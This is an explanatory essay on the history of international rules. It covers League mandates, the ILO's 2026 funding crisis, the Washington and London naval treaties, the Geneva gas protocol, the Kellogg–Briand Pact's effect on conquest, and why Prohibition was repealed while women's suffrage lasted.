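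The Ethiopian crisis supports part of this argument, since Britain and France, the League's two leading members, were ready to give much of Ethiopia, a weaker member, to Italy to keep Italy as an ally. The Security Council supports it too, because its permanent seats went to the main victors of the Second World War.

Nearly everyone in the mandated territories that passed to the UN was living in an independent state by 1994, which is hard to explain if the mandates were meant to keep those territories permanently subordinate. Maiolo and Robson answer that the economic hierarchy outlasted formal empire. Other historians disagree about whether the League hastened independence. Susan Pedersen argues that it did, unintentionally, by exposing colonial rule to public scrutiny. Mark Mazower asks how long the mandates would have lasted without the Second World War and American opposition to colonialism.

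If Maiolo and Robson are right, the League's parts survived because they remained useful to powerful states. A historian with a more favourable view of the League could accept nearly the same explanation and add that the parts were useful to many other people. Counting the parts that survived can't show who benefited, and the answer probably differs from one part to another. A weekly report on cholera protects dockworkers as well as shipowners, while the mandates did much more for the countries that governed them than for the people who lived in them, at least until independence.

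### American withdrawals since 2025

The United States helped several of these bodies survive the 1940s and is now withdrawing from some of them. It has already left the WHO and was considering further exits in September 2026, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). The United States had been the WHO's largest donor. In May 2025 the WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, 21% below the original plan, and agreed to raise their own dues by 20%. The American withdrawal from UNESCO is due to take effect at the end of December 2026. The United States has left twice before, in 1984 and 2018, and returned both times.

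The Bank for International Settlements is the least exposed to cuts in government funding, since it doesn't depend on government dues. The UN funds the International Court of Justice, so the court would suffer if the United States stopped paying its UN dues.

The ILO's largest contributor, the United States, has stayed a member without paying its dues, which make up 22% of the regular budget. Le Poidevin and Farge (2026) of Reuters report that by 29 May it owed 257 million Swiss francs ($328 million), including its dues for 2026. In June the ILO cancelled the appointment of an American official, Sheng Li, as deputy head, a post that usually goes to the biggest donor.

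By 17 July, members owed the ILO 368 million francs, according to the Thai news site Prachatai (2026). That is almost a full year's income, since the American dues of 84 million for 2026 imply total dues of about 382 million a year. Under the ILO's constitution, a member normally loses its vote once its arrears reach its dues for the previous two full years. The United States seems likely to pass that limit in January 2027 if it pays nothing.

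Employers and unions have kept their influence during the crisis. The ILO's Governing Body has 56 voting members, of whom 28 represent governments, 14 employers and 14 workers. WOZ's *Internationale Arbeitsorganisation* (2026) reports that before the body chose a director-general in November 2026, the international federations of employers and unions agreed to back the incumbent, Gilbert Houngbo of Togo, against Spain's Yolanda Díaz. A candidate needs 29 votes, so the two groups could elect him with one government's vote. He won 51 votes, with five abstentions, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report (2026).

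Houngbo's new term as ILO Director-General runs until September 2032, and Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026) lists long-term financial stability among his aims. The Governing Body called a special session for 7 September 2026 to consider cutting about 120 posts, 70 of them permanent, according to the ILO Staff Union's Section of Former Officials (2026). Reuters' *ILO could face job losses if US does not pay dues* (2025) put an earlier plan to cut 295 posts at about 8% of the workforce, so 120 would be roughly 3%. The ILO has survived larger losses. It had nearly 500 officials before the Second World War and took about 40 of them to Montreal. It also lost about a quarter of its budget when the United States withdrew from 1977 to 1980.

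## Arms limits between rivals, from the naval treaties to the ban on gas

League members ended their embargo on Italy after eight months, partly because each was losing trade by keeping it up. Governments are similarly tempted to break limits on weapons, and no police force can stop them, but some limits have held for years. The five largest navies mostly kept to a cap on battleships from 1922 until it expired in 1936, and the armies in Europe made almost no use of poison gas against each other in the Second World War.

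### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose two governments agree not to build a certain kind of warship. One of them builds in secret and gains *g* a year for *k* years, until its rival finds out and the agreement collapses. Every year after that, it loses *v* compared with what it would have had if both had kept the agreement. Each year also counts for *d* times as much as the year before, so if this discount factor is 0.9, a gain of 100 next year is worth 90 today.

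Added up over time, the gains from cheating are *g*(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*) and the losses are *v* × *d*^*k*/(1 − *d*). Complying pays if the gains are no bigger than the losses, which means when

*g*(1 − *d*^*k*) ≤ *v* × *d*^*k*

If *g* equals *v*, the agreement holds as long as *d*^*k* is at least a half. With *d* at 0.9, *d*^*k* is 0.53 after six years and 0.48 after seven, so the agreement holds only if the rival detects cheating within six years. If the gain from cheating is three times the loss from the agreement's collapse, the rival has to detect it within two years.

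A cheat keeps its lead until its rival responds, which can take years even after the cheating is discovered. So *k* should include the time needed to respond as well as the time needed to detect. A known end date also weakens an agreement, because the penalty ends on that date too. If cheating takes three years to discover, nothing deters it during the agreement's last three years.

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that armies obeyed the laws of war mainly when they expected their opponents to do the same, and that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Inspections would reveal violations sooner, but governments often refuse them because an inspector who counts a country's weapons may also learn where it is vulnerable.

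### Hughes names the ships

In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by telling the delegates which battleships he wanted to scrap. His proposal, printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, began with American ships. The United States would give up 15 unfinished ships, on which it had already spent over $330 million, and 15 older ones. Britain would scrap 19 old ships and cancel four new ones. Japan would scrap 17, some of them unfinished, and drop its plans for eight more. Nobody would start a new battleship for ten years.

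The delegates signed a treaty in February 1922 that kept most of this. In the table, the tonnages given up come from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), by Michael Krepon, and the limits come from the treaty's text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). "Battleships" here includes battle cruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured.

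| Country | Battleship tonnage to give up in Hughes's offer | Tonnage given up under the treaty | Long-term limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 846,000 | 771,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 583,000 | 591,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 449,000 | 415,000 | 315,000 |

The limits set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the American, British and Japanese navies. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping, and in return the United States finished two more ships and Britain could build two.

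Japan's admirals had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes their message to the Japanese delegate, in which they admitted that Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically". They expected a much fiercer building race if the conference failed. In the model's terms, *v* was large for Japan because it would probably have lost that race. Japan also won a promise that Britain and the United States would not build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which made it hard for either country to fight near Japan.

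No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Each navy had six months to make its surplus ships unfit for war, by removing the guns and other equipment, and another year to finish scrapping them. Governments had to tell each other when they started and completed a replacement, and how big it was. The treaty provided for no inspections, but battleships hardly needed them. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) points out that a warship is easy to measure and hard to hide, and that nobody can build one in a hurry or convert it from something else.

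### The race moves to cruisers and carriers

Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the final treaty left these out. It let navies build as many cruisers as they liked but limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so designers packed as much fighting power as they could into that tonnage. Japan intended its heavy cruisers to stand in for the battleships it couldn't have.

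Some of the cruisers also exceeded the tonnage limit. Japan declared that its *Nachi* and *Atago* classes complied, but Hall reports that they displaced about 3,000 tons too much. Understating a ship's displacement has a much longer *k* than secretly building a battleship, because a foreign attaché can count the cruisers in a harbour but can't weigh them.

The treaty did cap aircraft carriers, but it allowed Britain and the United States 135,000 tons each, well above the 80,000 Hughes had offered. It also let navies turn some of the big hulls they would otherwise have scrapped into carriers. The *Lexington*, *Saratoga*, *Akagi* and *Kaga* all began as ships that Hughes had proposed to scrap, and aircraft from the *Akagi* and *Kaga* attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, argue that the treaty's rules did a lot to encourage carriers,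 since they left navies little room for battleships and plenty for carriers.

A conference in 1927 failed to limit the smaller ships, but another in London in 1930 limited them for Britain, the United States and Japan. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, the treaty allowed Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers, 60% of the American figure, and 100,450 tons of light cruisers, or 70%. Japan got equality in submarines. All five powers also agreed not to start replacing battleships before 1937. Hall thinks the treaty headed off a cruiser race between Britain and the United States, whose fleets of smaller ships then stayed about the same size until 1934.

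In Japan the London treaty caused a constitutional crisis. Many naval officers had resented the lower ratio from the start. On the day Japan accepted it at the Washington conference, Admiral Katō Kanji declared that for him war with America had begun. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the London terms. The army seized Manchuria the next year, although Japan had renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact. By 1932 the liberal politicians who had defended naval limits were out of power.

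Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty. Under the treaty's terms, one country's notice ended the agreement for everyone after two years, so the limits expired on 31 December 1936. Japan had already timed many new ships for completion in 1937. In November 1937 it started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. Britain, France and the United States signed a looser treaty in 1936, which allowed them to exceed its limits if countries outside the treaty did.

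### Did it leave the compliant weaker?

The treaty's defenders can point out that for a decade nobody had to pay for a battleship race. Hall adds that it let Britain give up naval supremacy to the United States with little friction. Britain couldn't have afforded to compete, and it needed American goodwill and industry in any large war. According to a review in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, the naval historian John Jordan doesn't regard the treaty as disastrous for any of the five signatories.

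Costlow blames the treaties for helping Japan to attack. Britain and the United States kept hoping for more arms control in the 1930s and were slow to rearm. By September 1941 Japan's government could see that the American fleet would soon outgrow its own, so it had a reason to strike early. Hall's view of the Pacific balance is similar. Japan built up to its treaty limits while Britain and the United States did not, and for some years it had more cruisers than the United States and more submarines than either country.

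But if Britain and the United States were below their limits, something other than the limits kept them from building more. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, later blamed Congress and the president, who had the public behind them. Even in 1936, American plans would not have brought the fleet up to treaty strength until 1942. Costlow himself argues that arms treaties usually confirm what governments have already decided. If he is right, the treaties caused little of the shortfall in ships and not all of the savings.

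The treaties probably did some harm by raising hopes of further limits. The British Treasury used each coming conference as an argument against spending on ships that the next agreement might abolish. The savings of the 1920s look real, and the naval weakness of the late 1930s resulted mostly from decisions in London and Washington, which the treaties made easier to defend.

### A one-page ban on gas

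Governments had tried to ban gas before. The Hague declaration of 1899 covered only gas released from projectiles, and in April 1915 the German army got around its wording by releasing chlorine from canisters at Ypres. A treaty signed at Washington in 1922 also banned gas, but it never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

The ban that lasted came out of a 1925 Geneva conference on the arms trade. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes how the Americans first proposed to stop exports of poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them defenceless against those that had one. Many of the chemicals had peaceful uses, so customs officers couldn't easily tell a weapon from an ordinary shipment. The delegates decided to prohibit the use of gas in war instead, and accepted a proposal by the Polish general Kazimierz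 Sosnkowski to add bacteriological weapons. They signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it came into force in February 1928.

The Protocol is barely a page long. It doesn't ban making or storing gas, and it has no inspectors. It binds the parties only towards each other, and many of them, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to use gas against any country that used it first. These reservations preserve the threat of retaliation that the model relies on, even though they make the ban look weak. Soldiers notice a gas attack within hours, so *k* is close to zero and whether cheating is worthwhile depends almost entirely on *v*. If the victim can't retaliate and nobody else will, *v* is zero and even a small gain is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

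Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, but from December 1935 its aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with, and the League's members imposed no lasting penalty. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China after 1937, and China couldn't respond in kind either.

### Why armies in Europe held back

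Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War. In May 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to use it on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happened)* concludes that deterrence rather than morality kept the stocks from being used. The Nazis had no general objection to gas, since they murdered more than two million people with it in extermination camps, where the victims could not retaliate.

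In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, Legro (2000) argues that fear of retaliation was only one of Germany's reasons for not using gas. When the war began, Germany could not yet deliver many of its newest agents. Its conventional attacks were succeeding without gas, and it later ran short of raw materials. In the model, all of this lowers *g*. Lamberth and Scharre argue more broadly that governments have been able to stigmatise gas but not nuclear weapons largely because gas is less useful to them.

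Deterrence doesn't explain as easily why the United States did not use gas against Japan. Price and Tannenwald, in *The Culture of National Security*, point out that Japan posed no threat of retaliating with gas, and that gas would have given the United States a clear advantage in some battles. The Protocol didn't bind the United States, which ratified it only in 1975. Price and Tannenwald take American restraint as evidence of a norm against gas that deterrence can't account for.

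Among American soldiers, the norm against gas was fairly weak. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* uses a 1944 survey of enlisted men in Hawaii, in which up to 91% supported using gas against Japan, though 67% wanted it only in retaliation and 24% were willing to use it first. Men who had been exposed to tear gas in training were less keen. But soldiers didn't make the decision, and President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first. Deterrence and the limited value of gas probably best explain why armies didn't use it in Europe, while the Pacific shows that the norm had some force of its own, at least among those in charge.

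### Why the gas ban outlasted the naval limits

An army with gas in its depots can retaliate within days, but a navy that discovers a rival's new battleship needs about four years to build its own. If the navy takes a year to notice and four more to respond, *k* is five, just inside the limit of six when *g* equals *v* and *d* is 0.9. The gas ban therefore had a much wider margin between countries that both had gas.

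The two agreements also broke in different ways. Japan's notice of withdrawal ended the naval limits for all five countries. Italy's gas attacks did not release Britain and Germany from their promises to each other, so the Protocol could still be useful in Europe after it failed in Ethiopia.

The model is less useful for explaining why Japan changed its mind. Japan's government left the treaty legally, after nationalists who cared much less about good relations with the West had gained power, and not because another country had caught it cheating. The model treats *g* and *v* as fixed and the government as a single actor with steady aims, so it can show that such a change would be dangerous but can't predict it. It also doesn't cover the cruisers and carriers, because it is a model of cheating, and building what a treaty permits isn't cheating.

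### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went beyond the Protocol by banning the development, production and storage of biological weapons. Its parties promised never to have them, whatever anyone else did. But it had no inspectors, and a laboratory is much easier to hide than a battleship or a gas attack. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. With *k* at 14 and *d* at 0.9, complying is worthwhile only if *v* is at least 3.4 times *g*.

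Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s gave governments a reason to strengthen the ban. Iraq was a party to the Protocol, but it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in Halabja in 1988. In 1987 the UN set up a procedure for investigating alleged chemical attacks, with the Protocol as its legal basis. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession as well as use, and an organisation in The Hague inspects factories and has supervised the destruction of stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. Reservations that allowed retaliation would conflict with the newer treaties, and most parties to the Protocol have withdrawn theirs.

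The Protocol is still in force in 2026. Zanders counts 146 parties as of April 2025, and says most governments and lawyers think it now binds countries that never joined. Violations continue, mostly against people who can't retaliate in kind. Syria joined the Protocol in 1968, but its government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin in August 2013. Within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, it joined the 1993 convention. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors later found that it had gone on using sarin and chlorine.

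In 2024 and 2025 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found CS, a riot-control gas, in samples from the Ukrainian front, but it did not say who had used it. Police may use CS on crowds, but the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers attacked with gas can't tell tear gas from something deadlier and may respond as if it were the deadlier kind.

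## Whether outlawing war in 1928 changed what states do

In August 1928, 15 governments met in Paris and renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact. More than 60 eventually joined, including every major country that fought in the Second World War. Historians have mostly treated the pact as a joke, but two Yale law professors, Hathaway and Shapiro (2017), argue in *The Internationalists vs. the Realists and Neocons* that it started a change in the law that made conquest rare.

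### A treaty with two working sentences

The idea came from American campaigners. Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer, founded a committee for the "outlawry of war". In March 1927 James Shotwell, a historian at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which backed the campaign, took the idea to the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact to Outlaw War* explains that Briand liked it because an American promise never to fight France would let France interfere with American trade in a future war against Germany without bringing the Americans in. In April Briand publicly proposed a treaty between France and the United States, in a letter Shotwell had helped draft.

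Frank Kellogg, the American Secretary of State, saw that Briand wanted a special promise for France, but petitions in favour of the offer soon had more than two million signatures. He stalled until December and then suggested inviting every country to sign, which would leave France with no special promise. Briand had recently won the Nobel Peace Prize and could hardly object. The US Senate, which approved the treaty in January 1929, also voted to pay for 15 new warships.

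*How Not to End War* (Glennon, 2017) quotes the pact's two operative articles. In the first, governments condemn war as a way of settling disputes and "renounce it, as an instrument of national policy". In the second, they agree to settle all disputes by peaceful means. The text makes no exception for self-defence, although Kellogg assured senators that the right remained. It also sets no penalties and names nobody to decide who has broken it, whereas League members had at least promised each other an embargo against violators. The pact has no end date and is formally still in force. Glennon, who once advised a Senate committee, remembers a State Department lawyer showing him a ratification that had just arrived, decades late.

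### The case that it worked

Before 1928, a government that won a war could lawfully keep the land it took. Neutral countries had to treat both sides alike, so they could not lawfully impose sanctions on the aggressor. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that both rules lost their basis once war became illegal.

Japan's invasion of Manchuria in September 1931 was the pact's first test. In January 1932 Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any situation created in breach of the pact. The League soon took the same position. In their reply in *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), Hathaway and Shapiro point out that a conqueror can't easily sell resources from land that nobody recognises as its own, or even get mail delivered there. In terms of the arms-limits model, non-recognition lowers *g*, the gain from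 breaking the rule.

Lawyers found other uses for the pact. In 1941 the American attorney general, Robert Jackson, relied on it to justify sending arms to Britain while the United States was neutral. After the war, according to World History Commons, it served as a legal basis for the charge of "crimes against peace" at the Nuremberg and Tokyo trials. Hathaway and Shapiro also found that the pact's ghostwriter wrote the first draft of the United Nations Charter and began it with the pact's language. Article 2(4) of the Charter bans the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence.

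To test whether behaviour changed too, Hathaway and Shapiro collected more than 800 transfers of territory between states from 1816 to 2014 and picked out those that involved force. Conquests averaged 1.21 a year before 1928 and 0.26 a year after 1948. Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, a reprint of their New York Times article, puts the average state's yearly chance of being conquered or losing land to conquest at 1.33% in the earlier period and 0.17% in the later one. If the risk was constant within each period, a state's chance of losing land this way at least once in 75 years fell from about 63% to 12%.

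The number of conquests fell by a factor of 4.7. The risk to an average state fell further, by a factor of 7.8, because there are now many more states. Conquests also got smaller. Dividing the area taken each year by the number of conquests gives an average of about 244,000 square kilometres before 1928 and 57,500 after 1948.

Hathaway and Shapiro rely heavily on what happened to land seized between 1928 and the end of the Second World War. After the war, China got Manchuria back, Ethiopia was free of Italy, and Germany lost its conquests across Europe. They stress that these reversals covered land taken since 1928, not just since the war began in 1939. Britain, France and the United States took almost nothing for themselves, although they had won. The Soviet Union kept a good deal of land, which the other Allies accepted for the sake of peace.

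### Twenty years with almost no change

Conquest became rarer only about two decades after the pact, which makes it hard to credit the pact for the decline. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky points out in War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law* that conquests continued at 1.15 a year over those two decades. That makes about 23 conquests, compared with 24 at the earlier rate and about five at the rate since 1948. By the time the number fell, the United States had nuclear weapons and by far the strongest economy, and the UN existed. Gunitsky thinks Hathaway and Shapiro's own data support explanations like these.

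Gunitsky and Glennon also give a simpler explanation, that the land was returned because the countries that had seized it lost the war. The return to roughly the borders of 1928 is weaker evidence of the pact's effect than it seems. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 was the first of the Axis powers' major conquests after the pact, so undoing those conquests would have restored much the same borders even if nobody had remembered the pact. The Allies also took Taiwan and Korea from Japan, which had held them since 1895 and 1910. The Soviet Union, which was on the winning side, kept most of the land it had taken.

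Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the rules began to change in 1932 and were in place by 1945, too early for nuclear weapons or NATO to explain the change. They also ask why the United States didn't use its brief nuclear monopoly to expand. In 1846 it had gone to war with Mexico over unpaid debts and taken much of the present American West. They accept that the pact could not have worked by itself, and that fulfilling its promise took another world war and the UN.

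Their reply about dates shows that the law changed early, but the critics are asking about behaviour, which changed late. American restraint in 1945 is much better evidence, because the United States could have kept territory and chose not to, but there are other explanations for it. John Mueller, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that the First World War had already turned people in developed countries against war, and that the pact merely recorded this. He thinks the world would have turned out pretty much the same without the pact.

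Hathaway and Shapiro answer that if two fires burn down a house, each is a cause, even if either alone would have been enough. They add that Stimson named the pact in his note. This doesn't prove that he needed it, since a government that has decided to object will cite whatever treaty is available. But he had few treaties to choose from. The League Covenant protected members' "territorial integrity", a phrase the UN Charter later borrowed, but the United States had never joined the League. The pact was the only general promise against war that bound the United States, Japan and China.

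Some of the legal change also predated the pact. Brazeal notes in *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict* that a 1907 Hague convention had already restricted wars to collect debts, the kind of war Hathaway and Shapiro use to illustrate the old order.

### What counts as a conquest

The pact's drafters wanted to end war altogether, so a fall in conquest is only a partial success. Hathaway and Shapiro defend the narrower measure because land used to be a main reason for going to war. Glennon objects that their definition of conquest is too narrow because it excludes wars of independence, wars by multinational organisations such as NATO, and cases where the winner claims no sovereignty or destroys the losing state completely. The definition therefore leaves out North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

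Glennon also compares deaths in battle. The 47 wars between states that began from 1820 to 1929 killed an average of 224,000 people each, and the 48 that began from 1930 to 2004 killed an average of 449,000. But the Second World War accounts for 77% of the later deaths, so the average is a poor guide to a typical war since 1945. His objection to the definition is stronger, because a government that wants to control a neighbour can install a friendly regime instead of moving the border.

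*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) uses new data on attempts at conquest, including failed ones. It finds that attempts to take whole countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of them stayed far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, governments often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now they more often seize a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and hope the owner won't fight for it, which Altman calls a fait accompli. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), his recent book extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and finds that the fait accompli has become the main form of conquest.

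Seizures of small, weakly defended places have not declined. Altman concludes that governments avoid war more than they respect borders, and that the decline of war changed conquest, not the other way round. Hathaway and Shapiro's figures are compatible with this, since the area taken per conquest fell about as steeply as the number of conquests.

### Restraint among empires

Governments showed some restraint in taking territory even before 1928. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that European states took no territory from each other's formal colonies between 1815 and 1914, though they had often done so in the eighteenth century. Britain came close to war with Russia in 1885 over Panjdeh, on the Afghan frontier, and with France in 1898 over Fashoda, in Sudan, but neither dispute led to war.

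Goettlich attributes this to rules that Europeans applied only among themselves. They agreed on precise boundaries, treated each other as "civilised" and thought a war between colonial powers would damage trade and undermine their claim to be improving the places they ruled. Within Europe, nationalists could claim land across a border because their own people lived there, and conquest continued. The same governments conquered Africans and Asians with great violence. The arrangement broke down in the First World War, when the Allies seized Germany's colonies.

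This weakens the contrast between a lawless world before 1928 and a lawful one afterwards. The later change may still have mattered, because the old restraint didn't protect the people most likely to be conquered, whereas the UN Charter extends the ban to every state.

### How a rule might spread with nobody to enforce it

Suppose that a conquered province is worth 10 a year to its new ruler if every other country trades with it normally, and 4 if none does. Soldiers to hold it cost 6. With everyone trading, the conquest earns 4 a year. With nobody trading, it loses 2. If a share *r* of the trade stops, the conqueror's yearly profit is

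10 − 6*r* − 6 = 4 − 6*r*

so conquest stops paying once *r* is above two-thirds. Nobody has to send an army. But refusing to trade is costly, as League members found over Ethiopia. Japan kept Manchuria until 1945 despite the refusals to recognise its rule.

The rule could also strengthen itself. When governments expect borders to hold, small countries can survive without large armies, and more of them form. The number of sovereign states more than tripled in the seven decades after the war. Most of these countries are weak, so they have good reason to object when a strong one takes land. Hathaway and Patrick (*Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, 2025) add that governments that break the ban usually feel obliged to claim self-defence. Such claims show that the rule has some influence, though bad ones weaken it.

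When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union called it illegal and imposed sanctions. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that if conquest had merely become unprofitable, the annexation would have puzzled other governments, not outraged them. But the persistence of small seizures is evidence against a norm that governments follow out of conviction, because the law protects an empty island as fully as a city. It is weaker evidence against the claim that non-recognition changed governments' incentives, since an empty island has no exports to lose. A rival explanation, which Lawfare's *Laws of War* attributes to the political scientist Stephen Walt, is that nationalism made occupied people too difficult to rule. This explanation also predicts fewer conquests of cities but no fewer of empty islands.

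The pact probably contributed to the decline of conquest by giving the Allies a rule to build on, but there is little evidence that it would have reduced conquest without their victory. Nobody has separated its effect from those of nuclear weapons, American power and the UN, and that may be impossible because most of the change came after one enormous war.

### The norm under strain, 2022–2026

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions that September. This was not a small land seizure that Russia hoped Ukraine would tolerate. *The Return of Conquest?* calls the invasion the most threatening test of the norm against conquest since the Second World War. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, other powers may be more tempted to copy it, particularly if the transfer wins international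 recognition.

In an online essay, Vandenbroeck proposes judging a norm by how other countries respond when one breaks it. The results on that test are mixed. The United States, the European Union and their allies imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, but many countries kept normal relations with it. In the example above, the conqueror still gains overall if only half the trade stops.

President Trump then made threats of his own. By August 2025, Hathaway and Patrick noted, he had refused to rule out taking Greenland and the Panama Canal by force, said that Canada would become the 51st state, and suggested that the United States might own Gaza. They also pointed to China's building of bases on disputed reefs, and wrote that three of the Security Council's five permanent members seemed willing to abandon the ban on force. In January 2026 Trump said he would not use force to get Greenland, which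 belongs to Denmark, an American ally.

Earlier that month American forces had raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid is hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, but it was not a conquest, because the United States annexed nothing. Goettlich cites the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's argument that the ban on taking territory has encouraged powerful states to change other countries' governments instead. If she is right, raids like this can become more common while the norm against conquest survives.

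Scholars disagree about how badly the ban on force has been damaged and when the damage began. Terry, in *The Abandonment of the Ban on the Use of Force*, traces it to the late 1990s, when Western states began to intervene abroad in breach of the UN Charter, which he argues emboldened Russia. Hathaway and Patrick think the ban may be ending, but that a total breakdown of international order is unlikely for now. Goettlich expects governments to change how they apply the rule, as they have in the past, before they give it up altogether.

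The general ban on force looks weaker than the narrower norm against annexation. Hathaway and Patrick wrote in 2025 that no UN member had disappeared through conquest. Widespread recognition of Russia's territorial gains would damage the norm against annexation more than the Caracas raid did, because it would remove the main penalty that Stimson's policy was meant to impose.

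## Rules made hard to repeal, from Prohibition to the Colorado River Compact

The governments that renounced war in 1928 could go back on their promise without anyone's permission. Within a country, reformers can bind later generations more tightly by entrenching a rule so that an ordinary majority can't repeal it. American reformers did this twice around 1920, by amending the Constitution to ban alcohol and to give women the vote. The ban lasted less than 14 years, but women's suffrage is still in force and nobody has come close to repealing it.

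### How 13 states can block a repeal

An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states. Repealing one takes another amendment, which must meet the same thresholds. When there were 48 states, 36 had to ratify, so 13 could block a repeal. With 50 states, 38 must ratify, and 13 can still block a repeal.

Any 13 of the 48 states could block the repeal of Prohibition, and its supporters counted on this. In 1930, the 13 least populous states had about 5.8 million people, less than 5% of the US population. Morris Sheppard, a Texas senator who had sponsored the Prohibition amendment, said that year that repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The states ratified the repeal three years later.

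### Prohibition and women's suffrage

The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, in January 1919, and it took effect a year later. They ratified the Nineteenth, which barred states from denying anyone the vote because of sex, in August 1920. Roughly half the states already had their own alcohol bans by the end of 1917, and 15 had given women full voting rights before the national amendment. Since the two amendments were equally hard to repeal and both policies had similar state-level trials first, neither factor explains why only women's suffrage lasted.

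The suffrage amendment gave its supporters a way to defend it. About 26 million women of voting age gained the right to vote, at least on paper, and a politician who wanted to take it away would have had to face them at the next election. Men who had opposed the amendment kept their own votes. The main anti-suffrage organisation soon disbanded, and many of its members began to vote.

Prohibition gave its supporters no new power, and it caused harm every year. Drinkers had to pay more or break the law, and smugglers and gangs took over much of the trade. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimate that the ban at first cut alcohol consumption to about 30% of its earlier level, but that consumption then recovered to 60–70%. Some prominent supporters changed sides, including John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had donated to the Anti-Saloon League but came out for repeal in 1932.

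| | Prohibition | Women's suffrage |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Some donors and voters changed sides | Gained votes to defend it with |
| Opponents | Kept wanting to drink, or to sell drink | Lost little they could win back |
| Federal revenue | Lost the tax on alcohol | No direct loss |
| Enforcement | A growing force of agents and patrol boats | Little extra cost at the polls |

Taxes on alcohol had supplied about 30% of federal revenue in 1910. The government could give them up because it had a new income tax, but income tax receipts fell by more than half between 1930 and 1933. After repeal, alcohol taxes brought in about $259 million in 1934, nearly 9% of federal revenue. The federal Prohibition bureau was spending about $13 million a year by 1930, and the Coast Guard spent about as much chasing smugglers, so the lost revenue was about ten times the federal cost of enforcement. Donald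 Boudreaux and Adam Pritchard argue that the government's need for money was the main reason for repeal. The timing supports this, though the Depression also made voters want the jobs that breweries would bring.

Women's suffrage cost little to run because the polling stations were already open. It probably affected government spending. The economist Grant Miller found that local spending on public health rose after states gave women the vote, and that child deaths fell by 8–15%. The amendment stayed in force, but Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep most Black women from voting, as they already did with Black men, and Congress didn't effectively stop this until 1965.

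### How long entrenchment delayed repeal

In March 1932 the House of Representatives voted 227 to 187 against even considering an amendment that would have returned control of alcohol to the states. Prohibition still had an ordinary majority behind it, so it didn't yet need entrenchment to survive. The Democrats then won the November elections on a promise of repeal. On 5 December the House voted for repeal by 272 to 144, six votes short of the required two-thirds. A second attempt succeeded in February 1933, and the 36th state ratified the amendment on 5 December that year.

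Once a majority of the House wanted repeal, the thresholds therefore delayed it by about a year at most. They may have had a larger effect earlier, by making a campaign seem hopeless to opponents of Prohibition. Congress also bypassed the state legislatures, where rural districts that favoured the ban were overrepresented, and sent the repeal to specially elected state conventions, the only time it has done so.

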